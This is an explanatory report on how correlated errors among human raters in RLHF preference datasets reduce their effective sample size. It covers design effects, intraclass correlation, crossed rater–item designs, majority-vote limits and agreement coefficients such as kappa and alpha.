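# Measuring how independent the raters in human feedback datasets are

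## What a preference dataset records and what independence means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of fitting a language model's behaviour to human judgment. Workers called raters (also annotators or labelers) read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train the model towards the kind of response that raters choose. Developers also use this kind of judgment to compare finished models. They collect thousands of judgments because any single one may be careless or eccentric, and they expect the mistakes to cancel in the average, which happens only when raters make them separately. Fifty raters who all follow the same misleading instruction may supply little more information than one would alone. Measuring how independent raters are therefore shows how much evidence a dataset holds. The methods for doing so come from survey statistics,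 psychology and the theory of voting.

### One row of data

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater chose GPT-4's answer. A full row has a prompt, two responses, a code for the rater and the rater's choice. The prompt and its two responses are called the item, and the choice is called the preference label.

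Many rows in preference datasets are incomplete. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, researchers often have the time of each label but may not have a rater ID, and they almost never have information about the rater's workload, breaks or earlier reading. Without an ID, they can't tell whether two labels came from the same person.

Developers use the rows to train a reward model, a program that gives every response a score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

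P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximizing the sum of their log probabilities over all rows. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

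That sum assumes that every row is independent evidence and that a single scoring function r applies to all raters. Liu and colleagues draw attention to the second assumption, under which the formula gives the same probability of a choice whoever the rater is.

### Labels, items and raters

A developer who reports the size of a dataset may be counting labels, items or people, and these counts can differ by orders of magnitude. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of four yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The 33,000 prompts in the reward-model data therefore yield between 198,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, from a team of about 40 people.

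Pairs from one ranking are not independent, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. Ouyang and colleagues found the comparisons "very correlated within each labeling task". When they shuffled the pairs into one large set, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning it fitted the training pairs too closely and predicted new choices worse. They solved this by feeding in all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging over them.

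The counts diverge even without rankings, as in the public dataset MultiPref. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that MultiPref has 10,461 items built on 5,323 different prompts. Four raters from a pool of 227 labelled each item, two with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. That makes 41,844 labels, or an average of about 184 per rater. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) divided the labels into an earlier and a later part, and could use only the 80 raters who had given at least 50 labels in the earlier part and 10 in the later. It calculated margins of error by randomly resampling whole raters and whole prompts instead of single labels, which is sensible because a careless rater affects many labels.

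### What the labels are supposed to reveal

Which count matters depends on the target, which is what the labels are meant to measure. One possible target is the correct answer to an item. If the item asks who the president of South Africa is, a rater who prefers the wrong name has made an error. Another is the preference of a population, such as the share of users who prefer short replies. A third is which of two models is better overall, in which case each item is only one draw from many possible prompts.

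Whether a difference of taste counts as noise depends on what the developer wants to measure. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes an item from MultiPref about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response discusses the considerations in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Raters disagreed about which response was better. A developer who believes that the item has a correct answer will treat the minority's ratings as noise and go with the majority, but one who wants to know what users like needs to keep those ratings, because discarding them would hide how preferences differ.

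Small changes in wording can change whether a question asks for a preference or a judgment. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann note that asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union invites them to report a preference, while asking whether membership is "better for the UK" invites a judgment that could be true or false. Rating instructions often mix the two.

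In a comparison of models, raters' tastes are useful data as long as they resemble the tastes of the people who will use the models. If a vendor's raters all like long answers and one model writes at length, their shared taste will favor that model on every item and in the ranking. Adding raters on the same few prompts also doesn't show how the models would do on other prompts, so the number of prompts limits what the comparison can show.

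Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in about 39% of MultiPref items and 24% of items in HelpSteer2, another public dataset. They report that over 75% of the disagreements had to do with things like length, complexity or a vague prompt. The researchers coded the causes by hand, and when they tested their scheme on 50 fresh items from each dataset, they agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They also let one item have several causes. Taste therefore plays a part in most disagreements, but mistakes could also contribute to many of them.

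Other researchers define error by its cause. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) defines an error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness, a misread instruction or an interface fault. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) likewise distinguishes lapses of attention and unclear guidelines from disagreements rooted in belief and experience. These distinctions are sensible for cleaning a dataset, but for measuring dependence it works better to define error by the question the label is meant to answer. A rater may read carefully and sincerely prefer the longer response, and still be wrong if the question was which response is accurate.

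Raters sometimes label a response without having an opinion, so the label reflects neither a mistake nor a taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on. In the paper's tests on two datasets, dropping the raters with the most inconsistent answers reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Purely random answers would mostly have cancelled out, which suggests that these raters' answers were not purely random. The paper also notes that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, and that consistency checks can't detect this difference because each rater may apply their own meaning consistently.

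Independence does not guarantee the right result either. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a population in which 70% slightly favour one option and 30% strongly favour the alternative. The alternative has the higher average benefit, but a standard Bradley–Terry fit ranks the majority's option higher. More independent raters would only make that estimate more precise. Whether the result is wrong depends on whether the developer wanted the option with the higher average benefit or the one most people prefer.

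### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, finds three reasons in the literature why a developer should listen to raters. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system behaves.

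A moral question without an answer key shows what each reason requires. For example, one MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the practice, and the other lists some methods.

Under extension, the right label is whatever the designers would have chosen. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences as researchers, and Coyne classes their work as extension. The designers therefore want raters to share training and agree closely. Averaging doesn't remove a misreading shared by the whole pool, but the designers can label a sample of items themselves and correct the rest, which would work better than hiring more raters.

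Independence matters most when ratings are treated as evidence. The hope is that many fallible judgments will combine into a reliable one, which won't happen if they all make the same mistakes. Coyne cites Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants, in which the developers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and appealed to the wisdom of the crowd. But they also kept a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which Coyne thinks diluted the raters' judgment with the developers' own.

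Philosophers disagree about whether the pet question has a correct answer that raters' judgments could be evidence of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) requires only that some standard of correctness exist before the vote, and allows that a standard constructed by a society could serve. Coyne holds that the evidence model does not apply where reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter. On that view, raters' answers to such questions contain no moral errors that could be correlated. What a given public thinks about disciplining pets is still a factual question, and for that question the raters are a survey sample, so two hundred raters from one city are good evidence of what people in that city think.

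When raters' labels are treated as carrying authority, "independent" instead means free from the designers' control. Coyne compares the raters to a small legislature whose authority comes from random or representative selection. They lose that authority if they are chosen because they agree with the designers, calibrated on worked examples or overruled, even if their labels are uncorrelated. Recruitment introduces statistical dependence, because a pool from one vendor in one region is not a random sample of the public.

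### Agreement through the truth and agreement beyond it

Variance is the average squared distance of a result from its mean, and it measures how widely the result would scatter if someone repeated the whole exercise. When labels are independent, the average of 100 has one hundredth of the variance of a single label. Correlation measures how closely two raters' labels move together from item to item. A correlation of zero means that knowing one label doesn't help predict the other, while a correlation of one means that the second rater duplicates the first and adds no information. Positive correlation makes the variance of an average larger than it would be with independent labels, by a factor called the design effect.

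Raw correlation between raters is nevertheless a bad measure of how much information a dataset has lost, because competent raters ought to correlate. Suppose two raters who don't influence each other each pick the correct response 80% of the time, and response A is correct on half the items. They will both choose A on 34% of items, compared with 25% for two people tossing coins, because both tend to recognize the correct response.

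The remedy is to compare raters only on items with the same correct answer. Among the items where A is correct, each rater picks A 80% of the time. If knowing one rater's choice on these items doesn't help predict the other's, both pick A on 64% of them (0.8 × 0.8). Statisticians call this conditional independence, because the labels are unrelated once the true answer is known. Only the dependence that remains after this step is a loss of information.

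Now suppose the same raters share a weakness. On seven items in eight, each is right 90% of the time, but on the eighth, nine raters in ten believe a fluent falsehood. Each rater is still right on 80% of items overall. Under conditional independence, two raters would both be wrong on 4% of items, but here they are both wrong on 11%. Their error correlation, the correlation between their mistakes across items, is about 0.44. With independent errors, the majority of a very large pool would almost always be right, whereas here its accuracy levels off at 87.5% because the majority is wrong on every eighth item. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the general result that a huge group does only as well as its members' shared circumstances allow.

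One could also hold the fluent falsehood fixed by looking only at items that contain one. The raters' errors are then independent again, but most raters are wrong on those items. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. As an analyst holds more shared circumstances fixed, independence becomes more plausible, but it becomes less plausible that raters are usually right.

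The same reasoning applies to the other targets. If nearly everyone in a population prefers the short reply, two raters can both prefer it and still be independent. Independence is lost when raters from one pool lean the same way more than the population does, or when they favour one model for a reason that other users would not share.

### Where shared errors come from

Raters need never meet to make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry stresses that secret voting stops voters from influencing each other and still leaves their votes correlated, because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or sat in the same heat. In preference data the common causes are easy to name:

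- Instructions. At OpenAI the researchers answered InstructGPT raters' questions in a shared chat room, so one misleading reply could reach the whole team.
- Vendor. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe an industry in which a few vendors and platforms organise much of the work, often in a few regions, with common policies and schedules.
- Interface. A layout that favours the response on the left does so for everyone.
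- Background. Raters with the same schooling or first language may miss the same error of fact or take the same phrase as rude.
- Fatigue. Long shifts and distressing material can wear down a whole team in the same week.
- AI tools. Raters who ask the same chatbot which answer is right will copy its mistakes.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement by whether they lie in the data, the task or the rater, and separates systematic variation from random variation. Systematic variation is not necessarily shared between raters. If one rater always prefers bullet points, that preference is systematic, but it doesn't make the rater's choices correlate with other raters' choices unless they have the same habit.

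Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish two ways a shared error can do harm. It can shift the average, and it can make the estimate less certain than the number of labels suggests. As an illustration, suppose a fifth of all labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the more soothing reply. The average preference for that reply then rises by three points, whether strain affects raters one at a time or a whole office at once, but the estimate is less certain if it affects whole offices. An error common to every rater in a dataset is the hardest to notice, because it shifts the average without making raters disagree. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk wrote in 2026 that nobody had directly measured the intraclass correlation among RLHF raters, the usual measure of how alike the labels within a group are.

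## How correlation reduces the information in a pool of raters

A formula converts the correlation between raters into an equivalent number of independent raters. By this formula, a correlation too weak to notice between any two raters can remove most of the information in a large group.

### The variance of an average

Suppose k raters label the same item, each giving 1 if they prefer response A and 0 if they prefer B. The algebra is the same for scores on a scale. Each label differs from the target by some error. We assume for now that the errors average zero, each rater's errors have variance σ², and any two raters' errors have correlation ρ. The covariance of two raters' errors is then ρσ².

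The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. With k raters there are k variances and k(k − 1) ordered pairs. Turning the sum into an average divides the variance by k²:

Var(average) = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = (σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Independent labels would give σ²/k, so the bracket at the end is the design effect. Dividing k by it gives the effective sample size:

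Effective sample size = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The same variance can be written as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k. The second term shrinks as more raters join, but the first stays constant because it is the part of the error they share. The effective sample size can therefore never exceed 1/ρ.

| Raters (k) | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
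| 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Ceiling (1/ρ) | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

At a correlation of 0.05, three raters provide about a tenth less information than three independent raters would, and a hundred provide five sixths less. Margins of error grow with the square root of the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a design effect of 1.5, which widens a confidence interval by about 22.5%.

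The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced the design effect in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*, for surveys that question people in clusters, such as several members of one household. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, came to the same expression from another direction. They asked how many independent experts would leave a decision maker with the same uncertainty as a given group of correlated ones, and they described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, took up what one more correlated expert adds, which is usually very little. By the formula, an extra rater who joins k others adds

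(1 − ρ) / {[1 + (k − 1)ρ] × [1 + kρ]}

At ρ = 0.2 the second rater adds two thirds of an independent rater, and the eleventh adds a tenth.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, inverts the formula to find how many correlated judgments match n independent ones: n(1 − ρ)/(1 − nρ). At ρ = 0.1, it takes nine raters to match five independent ones and 81 to match nine, while no number of raters can match ten.

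Lee also looked for such correlation in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two AI models. Allowing for correlation between votes on the same prompt changed the margins of error by less than 0.1% for nearly all pairs of models, and Lee concluded that correlation was negligible. But prompts hardly ever repeat on the site, so almost no prompt had multiple votes that could be correlated. Lee did not group votes by voter, so the check could not detect correlation among one person's votes.

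### Unequal correlations and separate groups

*A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, by Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, derives Kish's result from a model in which all labels in the same cluster share one correlation and labels in different clusters are uncorrelated. Correlation varies more between pairs of real raters, because some pairs think alike and others don't. The formula is still exact for a plain average of labels with equal variance if ρ is replaced by the mean of the pairwise correlations. For example, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.206 among ten AI models acting as judges, which makes them as informative as 3.5 independent judges.

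Recruiting raters from more clusters raises the ceiling on their effective number. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with one label each and an assumed correlation of 0.1 within a cluster. The design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. If they all belonged to a single cluster, their effective number would be less than ten. Each cluster has a ceiling of ten, so the ceiling for all five is 50. Hiring another 1,000 people into the same five clusters would raise the effective number from 48 to 49, while hiring them into five new clusters would double it.

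Correlations between human experts can be much higher than 0.1. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages, with a mean correlation of 0.60 between forecasters. In other studies it cites, experts' correlations ran from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. With a correlation of 0.60, the formula makes the thirteen forecasters equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones. But these are correlations between forecasts, and good forecasters agree partly because they are right. Clemen and Winkler's analysis concerns correlations between errors, so 1.6 is probably too low.

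Broomell and Budescu also modelled how such correlations arise. In their model, each judge takes a weighted average of the available cues and adds random noise. Suppose one rater looks only at the length of a response and another looks only at its formatting. If the two features have a correlation of 0.6 across responses, and each rater's noise has as much variance as the cue, the ratings have a correlation of 0.3. The raters share no habit, but their ratings are correlated because longer responses tend to have more formatting. If the target is accuracy and neither feature is related to it, all of that correlation is shared error. A developer who recruits people with different habits therefore gains less when the features they attend to are correlated.

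### Estimating the intraclass correlation

The usual estimate of ρ is the intraclass correlation. Divide the labels into groups, and write label j in group i as

y_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij

Here μ is the overall mean, a_i is whatever the labels in group i have in common, and e_ij is the rest. If a_i has variance σ_a² and e_ij has variance σ_e², then

ICC = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_e²)

This share of the variance is also the correlation between two labels from the same group, because a_i is the only term they have in common. It can therefore replace ρ in the design effect.

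Analysis of variance estimates the ICC by comparing two numbers. With m labels in each group, the between-group mean square (MSB) is m times the variance of the group averages. The within-group mean square (MSW) is the average variance inside the groups. MSW estimates σ_e² and MSB estimates σ_e² + mσ_a², so a little algebra gives

ICC = (MSB − MSW) / [MSB + (m − 1) × MSW]

In this made-up example three raters label four items, and 1 means that the rater chose response A:

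| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Item 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grouping the labels by item gives an MSB of 0.556, an MSW of 0.167 and an ICC of 0.44. Twelve labels are far too few for a trustworthy estimate, but they are enough to show how versions of the ICC differ.

The calculation so far uses the one-way form, which ignores who gave each label. It suits data in which every item has a different set of raters. When the same raters label everything, a two-way form can separate the differences between raters from the remaining noise. Rater 1 chose A on three of the four items and rater 3 on only one, so part of the disagreement within items comes from differences in how often raters choose A. The consistency version of the two-way ICC excludes those differences and measures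 only whether raters order the items alike, while the absolute-agreement version counts them as disagreement.

Each form also comes in a single-rating and an average-rating version. The single-rating ICC describes one person's label. The average-rating ICC describes the mean of k labels, and the Spearman–Brown formula, an old result from psychological testing, connects the two:

Average-rating ICC = k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

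| Form of the ICC by item | Single rating | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Two-way, absolute agreement | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Two-way, consistency | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The same twelve labels therefore give ICCs from 0.44 to 0.75 depending on the form, so an ICC is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which form they used. Calculating the design effect requires the single-rating form, because ρ is the correlation between two individual labels.

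### Why a high correlation can be good or bad news

A high ICC by item is usually good, because it means that most of the variation in the labels comes from differences between items, which the raters are supposed to detect. Psychologists call this reliability. A high ICC by rater means that one person's labels resemble each other whatever the item, as they would if the person always chose the response on the left. Each further label from that rater then repeats much of what the earlier ones showed. A high ICC by pool means that the labels from all the raters one vendor recruited resemble each other in this way, so further labels from that pool also repeat much of what the earlier ones showed.

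Even when the ICC by item is low, the average of many raters can be reliable. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a 1924 experiment in which Gordon had 200 people rank ten objects by weight. Individual rankings had an average correlation of 0.41 with the true order, while the averaged ranking had a correlation of 0.94. A year later, Kelley showed that the Spearman–Brown formula accounts for the improvement.

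Gordon's result also gives a rough idea of how much error her participants shared. If two people's rankings have nothing in common except the truth, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with the truth, here 0.41 × 0.41, or about 0.17. A common rule of thumb calls an ICC below 0.40 poor, yet a hundred raters with an ICC of 0.17 have an average-rating ICC of 0.95. Broomell and Budescu quote a formula of Hogarth's from 1978 for how well a group average tracks the truth. As the group grows, the correlation between its average and the truth approaches

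(one rater's correlation with the truth) / √(mean correlation between raters)

This figure is exactly 1 when raters are correlated only through the truth, and any shared error lowers it. A figure of 0.94 implies a mean correlation between participants of about 0.19 at most, so they shared very little error. Their task had a physical answer, which was an advantage. Raters who all prefer long responses could easily be more correlated than the truth alone would make them.

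Accurate raters tend to agree even when their errors are independent, so putting the correlation between their labels into the formula can make them look redundant. The two raters in the earlier example were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, yet their labels have a correlation of 0.36. With that correlation, the formula would count five such raters as about two, when the right number is five. For the raters who believed a fluent falsehood, the error correlation was 0.44, and the formula correctly reduces five raters to 1.8.

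*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) studies AI models that judge the same answer repeatedly. It avoids the mistake by computing the design effect separately for correct and incorrect answers. Within each group, it divides the observed variance of the acceptance rate by the variance that independent verdicts would have. In the pooled data, the verdicts of two reasoning models appeared much more correlated than those of the others, but the difference vanished after this separation because it had come from the two models' accuracy. The method requires trusted labels for which answers are correct. Without them, an ICC by item mixes agreement that comes from raters being right with agreement that comes from shared errors.

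### When every rater judges every item

Labels often belong to two kinds of group at once, because each comes from a rater and concerns an item. Suppose that R raters each judge the same I items, which makes N = R × I labels, and that the target is an average over all raters and items like these, such as the share of users who prefer one model. Write each label as

y = μ + (rater effect) + (item effect) + (remainder)

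and let the variance components be σ_R², σ_I² and σ_E². In the overall average, the rater effects average out over R people, the item effects over I items and the remainders over all N labels:

Var(average) = σ_R²/R + σ_I²/I + σ_E²/(R × I)

Let ρ_rater and ρ_item be the first two components as shares of the total variance. The remainder's share is then 1 − ρ_rater − ρ_item. Multiplying the equation by N and dividing by the total variance gives I × ρ_rater + R × ρ_item + (1 − ρ_rater − ρ_item), or

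Design effect = 1 + (I − 1)ρ_rater + (R − 1)ρ_item

In the example with three raters and four items, ρ_rater is 0.09 and ρ_item is 0.45. The design effect is 2.2, so the twelve labels carry as much information as 5.5 independent labels. Grouping the labels by rater and using the one-way form would give an ICC of −0.03 and show no rater effect. Data in which raters and items are crossed need a two-way model, because the one-way form treats the large differences between items as noise within each rater, which hides the raters' leanings.

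A small correlation can add more to the design effect than a large one if its multiplier is larger. Suppose 20 raters each judge 500 items, with a ρ_rater of only 0.02 and a ρ_item of 0.3. The rater term adds 499 × 0.02, or about 10, to the design effect, and the item term adds 19 × 0.3, or 5.7. The 10,000 labels then carry about as much information as 600 independent ones. Doubling the number of items raises this effective number to about 750, while doubling the number of raters, which requires the same number of labels, raises it to about 880. With 20 raters, the effective number can't exceed 20/0.02, or 1,000, however many items they judge. The report later covers studies that fit these variance components to real ratings, and simulations for planning.

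The terms in the formula depend on what the developer wants to estimate. If the developer wants to know only how people judge these particular 500 items, the item effects are part of the answer, so the item term drops out. If the developer wants to know only what these 20 specialists think, the rater term drops out instead. In a handbook on household surveys, the United Nations warns more generally that a design effect depends on the estimate as well as on the sample.

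Correlation can also make a comparison more precise. *Who Gets Named* (2026) measured how often AI models name individual people by giving four models the same 120 prompts five times each. The ICC by prompt was 0.258, so each prompt's 20 answers produced a design effect of 5.9, and the 2,400 answers were as informative as 407 independent answers for estimating an overall rate. But sharing prompts improved the precision of comparisons between the models. A prompt that makes every model name more people raises all four rates, and subtracting one model's rate from another's removes the increase. With one answer per model to each prompt, the variance of the difference would be about a quarter smaller than if each model had its own prompts.

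When each rater scores both models, severity cancels in the same way because a harsh rater marks both down, but a shared taste for long answers doesn't cancel.

### Unequal workloads

So far every rater has done the same amount of work. If rater r gives n_r labels, the covariances within that rater's work number n_r(n_r − 1), so a busy rater counts far more than in proportion to the labels. Adding these up over all raters replaces the number of labels per rater with

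ν = (n_1² + n_2² + … + n_R²) / N

This is the workload of the rater behind a randomly chosen label, on average. Busy raters supply more labels, so ν exceeds the ordinary mean workload whenever workloads differ. The same calculation for items gives the number of labels on the item to which a random label belongs, and the crossed formula becomes

Design effect = 1 + (ν_rater − 1)ρ_rater + (ν_item − 1)ρ_item

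When every rater judges every item, ν_rater is I and ν_item is R, which gives back the earlier version.

Ignoring item effects, suppose ten raters produce 1,000 labels and ρ_rater is 0.05. If each rater gives 100 labels, the data are worth 168 independent labels. If one rater gives 550 and the others give 50 each, ν_rater rises from 100 to 325 and the data are worth only 58. An analyst can avoid most of this loss by averaging each rater's labels first and then averaging the ten results, which gives an estimate worth about 149 independent labels.

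*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* describes the ordinary mean group size as a reasonable approximation when sizes differ, but it can be a poor one when they differ a lot. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) uses 946 documents of 3 to 197 sentences, with a mean length of 14.8 sentences and a ν of 26.4. At an ICC by document of 0.1, the mean gives a design effect of 2.4, while ν gives 3.5. The loss also depended on what the researchers estimated. Drawing whole documents instead of single sentences reduced the effective sample size by a factor of 3.1 for a threshold set at the 80% level and 1.6 for one at 95%.

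Owen (2007), in *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap*, derived the crossed variance with unequal counts and applied it to 100,480,507 ratings released by Netflix, which came from 480,189 customers and covered 17,770 films. Customers gave between 1 and 17,653 ratings each. The mean was 209 ratings per customer and 5,654 per film, but Owen's ν, which averages these counts over ratings instead of over customers or films, was about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films. If customers and films each accounted for a tenth of the variance, the design effect for the average rating would be about 5,700, and the full dataset would estimate that average less precisely than 18,000 independent ratings.

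Owen's main concern was the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets at random from the original and measuring how much the result varies. Drawing single ratings breaks up the groups and underestimates the customers' and films' contributions to the variance by factors of roughly ν. The pigeonhole bootstrap draws customers and films separately, with replacement, and keeps the ratings that the drawn customers gave to the drawn films. It slightly overestimates the variance because it triples the remainder's contribution, which hardly matters when each ν is large. McCullagh had already proved that no bootstrap is exactly right for such data. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* used the same general approach when it resampled whole raters and prompts.

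Owen tested whether customers give lower ratings on Tuesdays (3.596 stars on average) than on Sundays (3.616). In ten pigeonhole resamples, the average difference was about eight times its standard deviation, so chance is a poor explanation even after allowing for customers and films. That standard deviation was about 0.0026 stars. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of around 1.1 stars, it would have been about 0.0004 with independent ratings, so the design effect for this comparison is roughly 40. The design effect for the average rating could be in the thousands. It is much smaller for this comparison because many of the same customers and films appear on both days, so their effects largely cancel.

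### Errors that the effective sample size misses

All these formulas describe variance, but an estimate with a small variance can still be wrong. The expected squared error of an average is its variance plus the square of its bias. Bias that every rater shares doesn't shrink as the pool grows, and the variance components don't include it, because they all measure deviations from the overall mean μ. If all the raters come from one vendor, the vendor's influence is the same for all of them, and an ICC by pool can detect it only with a second pool for comparison.

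In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, strain among raters shifts the average preference by three percentage points. If the 1,000 raters are independent and divide about evenly, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way. If they carry only as much information as 48 independent raters, the margin is about 14 points, much larger than the shift. Beyond about 280 effective labels, the bias from this shift adds more to the expected squared error than the variance, and adding independent raters mainly narrows the interval without correcting the bias.

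Effective sample size also does not determine how often a majority vote is right. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.1. Suppose also that they share an accuracy that varies from item to item, and that their errors are independent once the item is fixed. The variance of whether a rater is right is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so the covariance between two raters is 0.1 × 0.21, or 0.021. This covariance equals the variance of accuracy across items. The correlation therefore fixes how much accuracy varies but not the shape of its distribution, which also affects how often the majority is right.

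In one pool, which one could call even, accuracy is about 0.555 on half the items and 0.845 on the other half. In another, the trapped pool, accuracy is 0.3 on 11.6% of the items, where something misleads most people, and 0.7525 on the rest. The two pools have the same mean accuracy and error correlation, and therefore the same effective sample size at every number of raters. Their majorities perform differently:

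| Raters per item | Effective sample size | Majority right, even pool | Majority right, trapped pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 79% | 81% |
| 101 | 9.2 | 93% | 88.4% |
| 1,001 | 9.9 | over 99.9% | 88.4% |

With enough raters, the majority is right on every item where accuracy exceeds one half and wrong on every item where it falls below. The even pool has no items below one half, so its majority is right on every item once there are enough raters, while the trapped pool's majority stays wrong on 11.6% of items however many people vote. With five raters, though, the trapped pool does slightly better, so a test on small panels would favour the pool that does worse with many raters. The effective sample size also can't be treated as an actual number of voters. The majority of nine independent raters with an accuracy of 0.7 would be right 90% of the time, which matches neither pool at 101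 raters.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves in general that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that shared circumstances push individual accuracy below one half. If they never push accuracy that low, correlation only slows the majority's approach to the truth. The paper also shows that under a common model, in which the shared influence follows a normal distribution, accuracy falls below one half in some cases at any positive correlation. A developer who uses majority labels therefore needs to know the share of items on which most raters are wrong, and neither ρ nor the effective sample size provides it.

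## Why agreement between raters does not show that they are independent

Without an answer key, developers can't count the items that most raters get wrong, so they tend to report how often raters agree. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) finds that developers commonly treat high agreement as proof of good labels. But raters also agree when they make the same mistake.

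### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, it is the average over all pairs. For preference data, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites figures of 73–77% for text summaries and 63% for judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness.

Some of this agreement is due to chance. Two people who choose at random between two labels agree on half the items, or on a third if they can also choose a tie. Chance accounts for more of the agreement when one label is common. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* gives the example of two raters who each use one label 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

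Chance-corrected coefficients measure how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for anything lower. Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each of two raters uses each label. In another of Artstein and Poesio's examples, two raters sort 100 utterances into statements and requests, and agree on 70. One rater labels 40 as statements and the other labels 30 as statements. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or 0.35.

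Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreement instead, as 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). It pools all raters' labels to find how common each label is, and includes a small correction for sample size. In the same example, alpha is 0.34. Its advantage is that it accepts any number of raters, missing labels, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. If two raters prefer the same response, one slightly and the other strongly, alpha can treat this as a smaller disagreement than if they had chosen opposite responses. Weighted kappa does the same for two raters. By that measure, Zhang and colleagues found agreement of 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

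The values depend on details that a reader may not see. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, warns that "kappa" can also mean Fleiss's kappa, which pools the labels as alpha does. The values also depend on how researchers record a choice. Broukhim and colleagues varied the order in which raters saw two responses. Alpha was close to zero when they calculated it on the raw choices of "first" or "second", because two raters who preferred the same response often had opposite labels. For the same raters' numerical scores of written responses, alpha was 0.23.

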